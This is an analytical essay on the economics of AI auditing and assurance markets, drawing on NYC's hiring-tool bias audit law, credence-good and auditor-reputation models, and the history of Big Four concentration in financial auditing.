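New York City's Local Law 144 came even closer to specifying a commodity. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The core of the audit is arithmetic. If a tool advances 60 of 120 men and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 45%, and the women's impact ratio is 45/50, or 0.9. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though the city's law sets no minimum.

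Software can easily run the tests that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. Eticas.ai, an audit firm, built a tool to automate them, which its founder and lead data scientist describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). Becoming an auditor is also easy. The law bars anyone who helped develop the hiring tool being audited, worked for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either, but it doesn't require any expertise. JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* points out that almost anyone else could therefore claim to be an auditor.

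At least part of the market now has posted prices. Langley (2026), writing for Bias Audit USA in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, quotes $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. According to the same page, other independent auditors start at around $1,500 to $2,000, and large firms often charge five figures for complicated work. The claims about rivals are sales material, but the firm's own price is decent evidence that someone will audit one tool for under $2,000.

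An earlier figure is much higher. The hiring software company Pandologic said an audit by its auditor could cost $20,000 to $75,000, according to SHRM's *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*. That auditor reviewed several algorithms, recreated the ways different customers used them, and advised the company on what to tell job seekers. Leaving that work out probably accounts for a large part of the gap, so the gap does not show that prices fell by 90% or more.

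Groves et al. (2024) interviewed people who sold services under the law. Two of them said that broader consulting on responsible AI, which the law does not require, was more lucrative than audits, which might be one-off or annual. When the required test becomes cheap, auditors can use it mainly to meet clients.

Low barriers to entry have not produced many equal-sized competitors. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 44 published audit reports from 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each accounted for 20% of the reports, and BABL AI for 16%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is roughly 1,300 to 1,600, depending on how the remaining reports are split among the other auditors. Seven equal firms would produce about the same figure. That is moderate concentration, but it is based on published reports rather than fees, so it could miss a good deal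 of unpublished work.

Many audits may be unpublished or may never have happened. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. *Null Compliance* does not conclude that the rest broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to count, and an outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the rules. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

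The price of an audit is unlikely to be the main obstacle, and lowering it would do little for demand if employers mostly fear a bad result. Fines can reach $1,500 per day, or $547,500 over a year, so a $1,950 audit would be a bargain if employers expected the city to catch them. They have more to lose from a bad result than from the fee, because lawyers and federal regulators could use it as evidence of discrimination. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Among the 386 impact ratios that employers did publish, only nine were below 0.8, and the study considers it unlikely that this is because most of the tools were fair.

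Published audits were often poor. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and that at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit based on random scores could show hardly anything about the tool. Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently, even though the law specified the formula. Under the law's definition the ratio can't exceed 1, because the comparison is always with the most-selected group, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

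Missing data was a larger problem. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected another 30 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 130, or about 35%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues ran a similar worst-case calculation on audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, but when they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%, which is still a lot for audits that mostly appeared to show no problem.

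The city agency in charge of the law rarely noticed such defects. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. An auditor would have gained little from careful work, since neither applicants nor the regulator could distinguish it from a $1,950 audit or from random numbers.

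### Audits tied to a setting

Routine assurance may not become a commodity, mainly because the same system can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. A hospital can tolerate more errors from a chatbot when a nurse reads every reply than when the chatbot answers patients alone at night. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance professionals and experts for *Going pro?* and conclude that one standard is unlikely to support a full assessment of an AI system. They argue that auditing AI in finance requires different skills from auditing it in social media, and that generative AI makes the problem harder because people use one model for so many purposes.

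Suppose the auditor in the cost example spends $3,000 on running and reviewing the tests, and another $20,000 on interviews with nurses, a study of how patients use the chatbot, and new questions for that hospital. With 500 clients sharing the suite, the average cost is $24,000. If the suite were free, the average would be $23,000, about 4% less. Cheap testing would therefore barely affect the price of such an audit, and a competitor with the same software would still need people who understood hospitals.

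This argument is sound about what a good audit requires, but less so about what buyers will pay for. Employers in New York set different score thresholds and hire for different jobs, so a hiring tool's effects depend heavily on who is using it. The law still allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and an employer may rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. This made audits easier to sell in bulk, because they did not have to reflect each employer's circumstances. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published figures from some of the same analyses of HireVue's tools.

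Settings also repeat, so if 300 hospitals use the same chatbot with the same patient-records system, an auditor can reuse most of what it learned at the first. Some of the $20,000 would then become a shared cost, like the suite, and the price could fall. Software could speed this up by drafting questions from each hospital's policies. A judgment about whether two nurses on a night shift can catch 14 bad answers is harder to reuse, because the next hospital may have four on that shift, or none.

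Unless an insurer or regulator demands evidence from the particular hospital, a vendor can choose between a standard certificate for $4,000 and a study of the hospital for $24,000. If the hospital can't tell whether the extra $20,000 bought careful work, the vendor has little reason to spend it.

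## Why buyers of assurance favor a few trusted names

A hospital that can't tell whether an extra $20,000 bought careful work can still find out who did the work. A well-known auditor has more to lose from a false report than an unknown auditor does, and its name is one of the few things about an audit that outsiders can see. Both are reasons to expect high-stakes work to concentrate in a few firms. But the first reason depends on the auditor having many clients, and only a handful of developers buy frontier audits.

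### A service that buyers can't judge

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define a credence good as one where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. A driver can tell that a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed a new engine. The earlier definition, a good whose quality stays hidden after purchase, also covers tuna, because buyers can't tell whether the boat used dolphin-friendly methods, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. An AI audit fits both definitions. The hospital may not know how deep an audit it needs, and it can't tell from the finished report how carefully the auditor worked.

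An expert can exploit a buyer's ignorance by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work that was never done. Buyers who are experts themselves seem to be less vulnerable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

In their model, competition can keep experts honest if buyers can verify what the expert did, or if the expert is liable for doing too little. This also requires that customers be alike, and that it be much cheaper for one expert to both diagnose and treat than to use separate experts. AI audits are often hard to verify because the evidence is confidential, and auditors often have little liability because contracts can limit what they owe. Buyers therefore have to rely on the auditor's reputation.

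Reputation can support only a limited amount of trust. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards, whose sellers could describe a card's condition themselves or pay an outside company to grade it. Sellers with better feedback were more likely to describe the condition themselves, while outside grading was more common for expensive cards. The paper explains this with a model. Suppose 30% of cards are in good condition and worth V, and the rest are worth nothing. Buyers will pay 0.3V for a card with no description and V for one they believe is good, so a successful lie gains the seller 0.7V. A seller who would lose $70 of future business by lying is therefore believable about cards worth up to $100.

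A hospital might likewise accept a vendor's word that its chatbot gets appointment times right, but not that it gets drug doses right. The outside grader in the model never passes a bad card, but an AI auditor could pass a bad chatbot, so the hospital also has to consider what the auditor would lose by lying.

### What an auditor stands to lose

Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) that large financial audit firms were more trustworthy because they had more clients to lose. Critics at the time complained that banks and investors favored these firms for no good reason.

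According to this argument, an auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn the client's business. Auditors bid less than that year's work costs to win the client, and recover the loss in later years, when the work is easier and the client would find it expensive to switch. Each existing client is therefore a source of future profit, and an auditor that lies to keep one client risks losing the profit from all the others. That profit acts as a "collateral bond", a phrase quoted in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986).

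A simplified version shows how many clients this takes. An auditor has N clients, each worth V in future profit, and finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, that client leaves and the auditor keeps (N − 1)V. If it signs a clean report instead, the lie comes out with probability d and every client leaves, so the auditor keeps (1 − d)NV on average. Honesty pays if

(N − 1)V > (1 − d)NV, which simplifies to d × N > 1.

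If one false report in five comes out, d is 0.2 and the auditor needs more than five clients.

| Clients | Value kept after an honest bad report | Average value kept after a false clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2V | 2.4V |
| 5 | 4V | 4V |
| 6 | 5V | 4.8V |
| 20 | 19V | 16V |

A firm that audits hundreds of hospital vendors passes this test easily, but a frontier evaluator may not. An evaluator that worked for all five developers at the White House meeting would only break even if one false report in five came out (d = 0.2). With three clients, it would pass only if more than one in three came out.

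Frontier evaluators' mistakes might be less likely to come to light than financial auditors' mistakes. A bankruptcy often exposes a bad set of accounts, but a model with a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may go years without anyone misusing it.

Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, and that DeAngelo's theory barely explained why clients would want better audits. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it, but Simunic and Stein found the link between the bond and discovery vague. An evaluator with a lot to lose has a reason to report what it finds and some reason to look harder, but it can still lack the skill to find a hidden ability in a model.

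### Unequal clients, tolerant clients and nonprofits

When clients differ in size, the share of the auditor's future profit that each provides matters more than the number of clients. An honest bad report costs the auditor that client's share, while a false report costs it all its future profit with probability d, so honesty pays only if d is larger than the share. An evaluator with ten clients, one of which provides 40% of its profit, therefore has much less reason to report honestly on that client than on the other nine. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) accordingly treats diversified fee income as the main private incentive for good auditing.

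Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. In the simple model, a 15% limit is strict enough only if at least 15% of false reports are exposed. An evaluator with only frontier clients would need at least seven, paying equal fees, to stay under that limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that frontier auditing may need a higher limit, or auditors that also work for other kinds of clients.

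Evidence from financial auditing gives a more favorable picture of auditors than the model does. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined local offices of the five largest accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up as much as 0.2% of a whole firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn of possible failure when the company was a large client of the office. Reynolds and Francis think the auditors feared lawsuits and bad publicity more than the loss of fees. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG and sent the paper to regulators who were considering new limits on auditors, but the result is still a reason not to assume that dependence always produces leniency. In the model's terms, d may be higher for famous clients, which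 include frontier developers, although auditors have reason to fear lawsuits only if someone is able to sue them.

Clients also don't always leave after bad news. A developer might stay because it wants to fix the problem, or because dropping a critical evaluator would look suspicious. If a client leaves only half the time, the condition becomes d × N > 0.5, so three clients are enough at d = 0.2.

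However, some clients may stay with an auditor caught lying, perhaps because they prefer a lenient one. If only half would leave, the auditor needs more than ten clients at d = 0.2. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models credit rating agencies that want a public reputation for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among the companies they rate. Agencies can be tempted to inflate ratings when there are few such companies, and there are also few frontier AI developers.

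A nonprofit evaluator may care about more than revenue. With three clients and d = 0.2, an evaluator gains 0.4V on average from a false report, so one that would give up more than 0.4V to avoid misleading the public will be honest. But a nonprofit may also need access to models to do its work, and could persuade itself that one lenient report is justified to keep that access. The risk is smaller for an organization with other work. In a discussion below *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" for Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence.

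### What pushes work toward a few evaluators

V cancels out of the simple condition, which makes it look as if profit margins don't matter. They do matter once an auditor can save money by skipping the work. If a false report also saves the auditor an amount s, honesty requires

(d × N − 1) × V > s.

The auditor in the earlier cost example has 500 clients and spends $3,000 on testing and review for each. If d is 0.05, the auditor stands to lose 24V by skipping that work for one client. When V, the future profit per client, is $1,000, the loss is $24,000, far more than the $3,000 saved. If competition has cut V to $100, the loss is $2,400, and skipping the work is more profitable. So when the price of routine assurance falls close to cost and makes it a commodity, buyers also lose much of their reason to trust it.

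*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) extends this argument with a model in which a certifier can accept a bribe to give a poor product the top grade, but loses all future business when buyers find out. In the simplest case, where inspection is free and the certifier keeps the whole bribe, a monopolist charging its most profitable price could collect a bribe worth six times its average profit per period. It stays honest only if its future business is worth at least that much. If two certifiers split the clients at the same price, each earns half as much from honest work but could still collect a whole bribe, so each one's future business must be worth at least 12 periods of its own profit. One certifier can therefore stay honest at a lower price than two, and competition tends to leave only one.

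*The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) also concludes that trust needs some protection from competition. In the paper's model, reputable auditors stay honest because they earn higher fees than disreputable ones. As more auditors join the reputable group, the difference in fees shrinks until taking a bribe is worthwhile. Newcomers can't join the group by refusing bribes, because investors take no notice. Most of the studies the paper reviews find that the largest accounting firms charge more, but several do not.

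Both models probably overstate how effective reputation would be for AI audits. Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate, and McLennan and Park assume that an investigation follows every business failure. If a false report on a frontier model could stay hidden, even a monopoly auditor might profit from lying.

Large fixed costs would favor a few frontier evaluators even if these theories about honesty are wrong. Each evaluator needs experts in every serious risk. Brundage and colleagues also describe protecting what auditors see through monitored devices, controlled work at the developer's offices and secure testing environments. If such a team cost $12 million a year and five developers each spent $6 million on outside evaluation, the total of $30 million could support two evaluators but not three.

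Developers also give only a few evaluators early or privileged access, while most get the same access as the public, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that has already handled one developer's secrets safely is an easier choice for another. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that the same outside evaluators recur across developers.

Finally, a client may choose an auditor because other people accept its name. Simunic and Stein describe companies that were happy with a local accountant but switched to a national firm when they first sold shares to the public, reportedly under pressure from the banks handling the sale. Investors could recognize the auditor's name even though they couldn't see how it had done its work. Hospitals' insurers could similarly push chatbot vendors toward familiar auditors.

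### What spreads the work out

Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly so that one firm's failure does less damage. This conflicts with DeAngelo's argument if each developer hires only one auditor. At d = 0.2, one auditor with six clients has a reason to be honest, but two auditors with three clients each do not. The conflict is smaller if every developer hires both, because each auditor then has six clients and might expose the other's false report.

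Specialization gives more firms a place in the market. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends cybersecurity specialists for cyber risks and biologists for biological ones, and few organizations are likely to be excellent at both. A firm's reputation can also be limited to one field. Simunic and Stein cite a study in which bank finance chiefs distinguished between large accounting firms mostly by their share of the banking industry's audits. But a market with four specialists may be four monopolies if each is the only one that can test for its kind of risk, such as biological weapons. The lead auditor that combines their findings and signs the conclusion could also end up with most of the public's trust.

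Conflicts of interest rule some firms out of particular jobs, which gives other firms a chance. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading that company's audit. They also note that developers may worry about secrets leaking through an auditor they share with a rival. An evaluator that promised to work for only one developer would solve that problem, but with an N of 1 it would never gain from honesty in the simple model. Strict rules can also backfire. Strausz points out that banning auditors from consulting reduces their future profits, and so reduces what they would lose by lying.

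Tests that outsiders can repeat most directly weaken buyers' reasons to favor famous names. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk, so the customer can check that the mechanic changed it. An auditor can offer a similar check by publishing its questions, settings and logs. If that raises d from 0.2 to 0.5, an evaluator needs three clients instead of six, and readers can check a newcomer's results even if they have never heard of it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a test often reveals mistakes in the original, such as biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording.

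Only part of an audit can be checked this way. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model, which the developer may not share. Rerunning tests also can't replace trust in the reviewer when the evidence is secret. Shlegeris distinguishes assessments that state the facts behind their conclusions from those whose readers must trust a judgment based on private evidence. He puts US government tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the first group and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which relied on company secrets, in the second.

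Publishing the questions also lets developers train their models to answer them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which evaluators could publish their tests or keep them private. Private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction in most cases, but further from it in a few. Buyers have to trust an evaluator more while its questions are private, though it could publish them after retiring the test so that outsiders can check its old results.

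## What concentration did to financial auditing

Company auditing is the longest-running test of the idea that buyers who can't judge quality will choose from a few well-known firms. The Big Four audit nearly all large companies in the United States and Britain, while many smaller firms compete for the rest. Researchers have found less harm from higher fees and lower quality than critics feared. A more serious problem is that regulators can't easily shut down a bad firm when large companies have only three others to turn to.

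### From eight firms to four

In the late 1980s, the eight large accounting firms began to merge with one another. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explains why in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). Clients had expanded abroad and wanted auditors with offices in many countries. They had also started using complicated financial products that only specialists could check, and a bigger firm could spread the cost of training those specialists over more clients.

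Six firms were left in 1997, when Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand announced a merger. KPMG and Ernst & Young soon announced one too, but dropped it after the Justice Department objected that the largest companies already had too few auditors to choose from.

The fifth remaining firm, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal. In 2002 the Justice Department charged Andersen with obstruction of justice for destroying Enron documents. Many clients left before the trial ended, partners and staff followed, and the firm dissolved that year. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005.

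More than 1,000 public companies had to replace Andersen as their auditor. The reputation model implies that a firm with that many clients had a strong incentive to be honest about any one of them, yet Andersen approved Enron's accounts. A likely explanation is that the partners who handled Enron had much more to lose from offending it than the firm as a whole did.

### Many small auditors, four large ones

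Just after Andersen's collapse, the Big Four audited more than 78% of US public companies, and those companies accounted for 99% of all public company sales, according to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). Over the next few years, the Big Four lost many small clients but almost no large ones.

| Client's annual revenue | Big Four share of companies, 2002 | Big Four share of companies, 2006 |
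|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 44% | 22% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% | 92% |
| Over $1 billion | 98% | 98% |

Among the smallest companies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) fell from 1,400 to about 800, the level of a market split equally among about 12 firms. Across the whole market it was still 2,300 in 2006, equivalent to just over four equal firms.

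Small auditors gained these clients largely because the Big Four gave them up. Officials at the largest firms told GAO they were short of staff after Andersen's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that greatly increased the work in a public company's audit. The firms dropped some small clients and raised fees beyond what others would pay. So a crowded lower tier can form even when no technology makes the work cheaper.

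The American market has a similar structure today. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) counts 230 firms auditing 6,286 companies, and reports that the Big Four audit about 90% of the "large accelerated filers", which have at least $700 million in publicly held shares. By contrast, Keohane (2024), in *Who audits public companies*, found that 122 firms shared the market for "smaller reporting companies". The six with the most clients had only 30% of that market, and 57 firms had one such client each.

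Estimates of the Big Four's share by value vary. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) gives them 69% of the $18.7 billion in audit fees for fiscal 2025, whereas GAO gave them 94% of fees in 2006. Ideagen's own figure has stayed near 70% for two decades, so the two sources must be counting different sets of fees. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) puts the Big Four's share at about 80%, measured by the stock market value of their clients.

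### Britain's 40%

In Britain, firms outside the Big Four increased their share of audits of public interest entities from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Public interest entities are mainly banks, insurers, and companies with shares or bonds on a regulated UK market.

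The challengers' 40% of audits brought in 9% of the fees. Since the average fee was about £1 million, the Big Four earned roughly £1.5 million per audit and the challengers about £225,000. Among the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock market, the challengers had 13% of audits and 2% of fees. The ten most expensive FTSE 350 audits cost about three times as much as all the challengers' public interest audits combined.

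The count also doesn't show which clients changed hands. Richard Crump reports in the accountancy magazine *AB* that challengers grew most among unlisted banks and insurers, and among small entities set up to issue bonds. Few outside investors care who audits these companies. One consultant told Crump that the Big Four had driven much of the change by discouraging or dropping businesses below a certain size. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Big Four Lose Listed Clients, Focus on Large Audits* (2026) describes the same pattern in early 2026, when all four firms lost listed clients in a single quarter while the total value of their clients rose.

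Still, some of the gains are substantial. Bloomberg Tax's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026) reports that mid-sized auditors had 43 clients in the FTSE 250, the tier below the 100 largest companies, up from nine in 2016. BDO alone went from two to 24. Challengers can evidently move from small clients to fairly large ones in a decade, but only three companies in the FTSE 100 used a mid-sized firm.

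### What large companies are buying

The prediction about AI assumes that buyers favor famous auditors because they can't judge quality. GAO asked large American companies for their reasons, and the answers support this only in part. In its 2008 report, 86% of Fortune 1000 companies said they were unlikely to hire even a midsize firm. Among large companies that would not use a firm smaller than the Big Four, 92% gave great weight to an auditor's ability to handle their size and complexity, and 80% to its technical skill. Fewer gave great weight to reputation or name recognition (65%) or to the expectations of shareholders, lenders and underwriters (54%).

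An audit of a large multinational can take hundreds of staff, and a company can see whether a firm has them. That part of the Big Four's advantage would exist even if everyone could judge audits perfectly. The survey may understate the role of reputation, though, because finance directors would probably rather cite technical skill than admit to choosing a name their bankers recognize. Smaller firms that wanted large clients saw reputation as an obstacle. Half cited a lack of recognition among clients, and 54% cited a lack of credibility with financial markets.

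Large companies rarely switch to an auditor outside the largest firms. Of 95 that left one of the largest US firms between January 2003 and June 2007, 88 went to another. In Britain, all 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

### Effects on fees

Audit fees rose sharply as the number of audit firms fell. For companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the median fee as a share of assets nearly tripled between 2000 and 2006. To find out whether concentration was responsible, GAO used data on more than 12,000 companies from those years to test whether fees were higher in industries where auditing was more concentrated. Its preferred model used a separate baseline for each company so that permanent differences between companies, such as unusually complicated accounts, wouldn't distort the result.

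Concentration had no general effect on audit fees, but large companies paid about 0.5% more in an audit market that was 10% more concentrated. For companies with over $1 billion in revenue, whose median fee was $3.2 million, that is about $16,000. By comparison, companies that had the new audit of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley paid about 45% more than those that didn't.

This is good evidence that new rules raised fees more than concentration did, but weaker evidence that concentration is harmless. The same few firms led the market in every industry GAO compared, so the model can show whether fees are higher where one of them is especially dominant, but not what fees would be with eight large firms. GAO warned that the results didn't prove fees were competitive.

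Other researchers disagreed about the effect of losing Andersen. According to GAO, Asthana and colleagues concluded in a 2004 study that Andersen's exit had weakened competition and let the largest firms charge multinational clients a bigger premium. Sullivan objected in 2007 that the study couldn't account for fee trends that had begun before Andersen fell. The firm's collapse and the new law came within months of each other, which makes their effects very hard to separate.

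### Effects on quality

Audit quality is harder to measure than price, so researchers often infer it from the client's accounts. Part of a company's reported profit depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. When those estimates are unusually large for that kind of business, managers may be manipulating profit, and a good auditor should have objected.

Most studies that use such measures reflect better on the Big Four than one might expect. *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality* (Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang, 2013) compared American metropolitan areas and found better accounts where auditing was more concentrated. It controlled for the year, so the general improvement after Sarbanes-Oxley is unlikely to explain the result. *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) compared 42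 countries and found better accounts where the Big Four together had more of the market. But the accounts of Big Four clients were worse in countries where one or two of the four firms dominated the others.

But *Have second tier auditors impacted auditor concentration* cites a 2012 study by Boone, Khurana and Raman that found companies were more likely to manipulate their earnings where auditing was more concentrated.

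These findings conflict partly because "concentration" covers different situations. A market of four equal firms has roughly the same HHI as one where a single firm has 40%, another has 30% and dozens of tiny firms share the rest. Francis and colleagues' results suggest that the first market would have better audits, but the index alone would not distinguish the two. The studies also measure different outcomes. Boone and colleagues looked at whether auditors let companies use estimates to reach profit forecasts, which could become more common even as accounts grew more accurate on average. All of this work is also observational. Well-run companies may prefer Big Four auditors, in which case good accounts would contribute to concentration as well as result from it.

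Inspections give a more direct view of auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, reviews samples of audits and records how often the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook report that in 2025 inspections, the Big Four's combined rate was 8%, compared with 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so the rates for ordinary audits are probably lower at all six firms. In Britain, fewer than half of the inspected public interest audits by firms outside the largest six had a positive outcome, according to CPIA (2026).

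A company that picks a famous auditor therefore gets some value for its money. But the Big Four's rate was 26% in 2023, when the market was just as concentrated. Quality at the same four firms improved by a factor of three in two years, so quality must depend heavily on other things, perhaps including how closely regulators watch.

### Too few to fail

After Andersen collapsed, regulators had to consider what would happen if another large audit firm closed. GAO simulated the loss of the smallest of the four remaining large firms, assuming its clients would move as Andersen's had. In the simulation, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose from 2,300 to about 3,000.

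This would affect large companies more than the index suggests. Suppose a bank uses Deloitte as its auditor, while EY values its assets and PwC designs its accounting systems. US rules don't let a firm audit a company it does such work for, so only KPMG is free to replace Deloitte. If KPMG closed, the bank would have to end one of its other contracts before it could change auditors. The lack of alternatives also protects Deloitte, because the bank can't easily replace it for poor work.

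A bank's difficulty in finding another auditor gives authorities a reason to be lenient with audit firms, a problem often called "too few to fail". In 2005 KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing in its sale of tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges, and the firm paid $456 million and survived. Arthur Andersen's collapse after its 2002 indictment gave prosecutors an obvious reason for restraint, but it may not have been the deciding one.

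Regulators had more freedom to act against BF Borgers, which had more clients among smaller reporting companies than any other firm in Keohane's ranking. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred it from auditing public companies, accusing it of deliberate failures that affected more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find new auditors quickly, but they had plenty to choose from.

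GAO reviewed proposals to prevent another collapse that would have made leniency official policy. Regulators would punish only the partners responsible instead of the firm, and the law would cap what auditors pay in damages. Critics answered that both changes would weaken the incentive to do careful work. Without a cap, however, a court award could put a large firm out of business even if regulators wanted it to survive. Auditors may have paid at least ten settlements or awards of $100 million or more between 1998 and GAO's report, and the largest firms said they couldn't buy enough insurance to cover the biggest claims.

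### Attempts to loosen the market

British rules require public interest entities to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years. Greg Simpson, head of audit at the challenger firm Forvis Mazars, told Crump that this let mid-tier firms compete for work they would never otherwise have been invited to bid for. The effect among the largest companies has been limited, as the 29 switches in 2024 show. A forced change also costs money. In an earlier GAO survey, more than two-thirds of large companies and audit firms expected a new auditor to raise combined first-year costs by over 30%. Rotation may still help by stopping an auditor from growing too close to its client, even if the next auditor is another Big Four firm. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses the same problem at lower cost by requiring the lead partner to change every five years while the firm stays.

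Limits on consulting had mixed effects on competition. Sarbanes-Oxley barred auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients, so that consulting fees wouldn't make them more lenient. Among large companies, 96% bought some non-audit services from the largest firms, and some of these purchases disqualified the seller from auditing the buyer. The law also opened up consulting work for smaller firms, which made large audits less attractive to them. In GAO's survey, 74% of midsize and smaller firms said they weren't interested in auditing more large public companies. Justice Department officials thought the limits might also have raised audit fees, because firms could no longer sell an audit cheaply, hoping to win consulting work from the same client.

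Joint audits would do more to change who audits the largest companies. In 2019, after a market study, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended that two firms, at least one of them from outside the Big Four, should jointly audit most FTSE 350 companies. It also wanted the Big Four to run their audit and consulting businesses separately. Joint audits would give a smaller firm experience and a reputation it couldn't get any other way, but the company would have to pay two auditors, and each might rely on the other to deal with a problem. The government then in office preferred "managed shared audits", in which a challenger takes on part of the work. A later government shelved the main reforms, so neither version has had a proper trial in Britain.

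The Big Four separated their audit and consulting operations. Simpson, who competes with them, doubts that this will change the market and wants stronger measures. Challengers grew in the FTSE 250 while companies were holding more tenders, the FRC was encouraging smaller firms and the Big Four were dropping clients, so it's hard to credit any one policy for that growth.

### Reputation in a new field

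Sustainability assurance is the closest test of whether auditors can use their reputation to move into new work. Companies publish figures such as their carbon emissions and pay an outsider to check them. When this market was new, engineering and certification firms such as Bureau Veritas had relevant experience, while accountants had famous names and existing clients. The Big Four are in a similar position as they prepare to sell AI assurance.

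The Big Four's share of sustainability assurance among FTSE 350 companies rose from 33% in 2019 to 40%, according to an FRC review described in Board Agenda's *Big Four firms' success threatens sustainability assurance choice* (2025). The FRC worried that their success could limit future choice. Their well-known names clearly helped them win this work, but their share was far below the 87% of the same companies' accounts that they audit, and specialists from outside accounting still had most of the market.

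Reputation may explain less of the gain than it seems to. The FRC also listed existing relationships and the convenience of using one provider for both jobs as possible explanations. A Big Four firm that already audits a hospital vendor's accounts would have the same advantages in selling it a chatbot audit. It would have fewer advantages with a frontier developer, where the scarce skill is finding dangerous abilities in a model.

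### Whether audit software changed shares

Financial auditors have used software to analyze clients' records for years, but there is very little sign that automation reliably shifts work to smaller firms. The Big Four's share of American audit fees has barely changed in two decades, according to Ideagen, and the gains by smaller firms in Britain have other likely explanations.

Software may favor large firms because they can spread its cost over more audits. EY told Ho and Flook that its inspection results improved as a direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. A partner at PKF Littlejohn, a challenger firm, told Crump that moving into public interest audits meant upgrading the whole firm's technology and methods, as well as hiring people. In a study of small-business audits, the FRC heard that smaller audit firms face barriers to adopting new tools. Most of this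 evidence comes from auditors themselves, and it largely predates software that can do long stretches of audit work unaided. If such software became cheap to rent, small firms might not need an investment as large as EY's.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The PCAOB can publish an audit firm's error rate because its detailed standards set out what an adequate audit must contain. No regulator could calculate a similar rate for frontier AI evaluators, since there is no agreed list of tests that a careful evaluator would run. Buyers therefore have to rely more on evaluators' reputations, which should concentrate trust more than in accounting. But the lack of a standard also lets a newcomer win attention with a better test.

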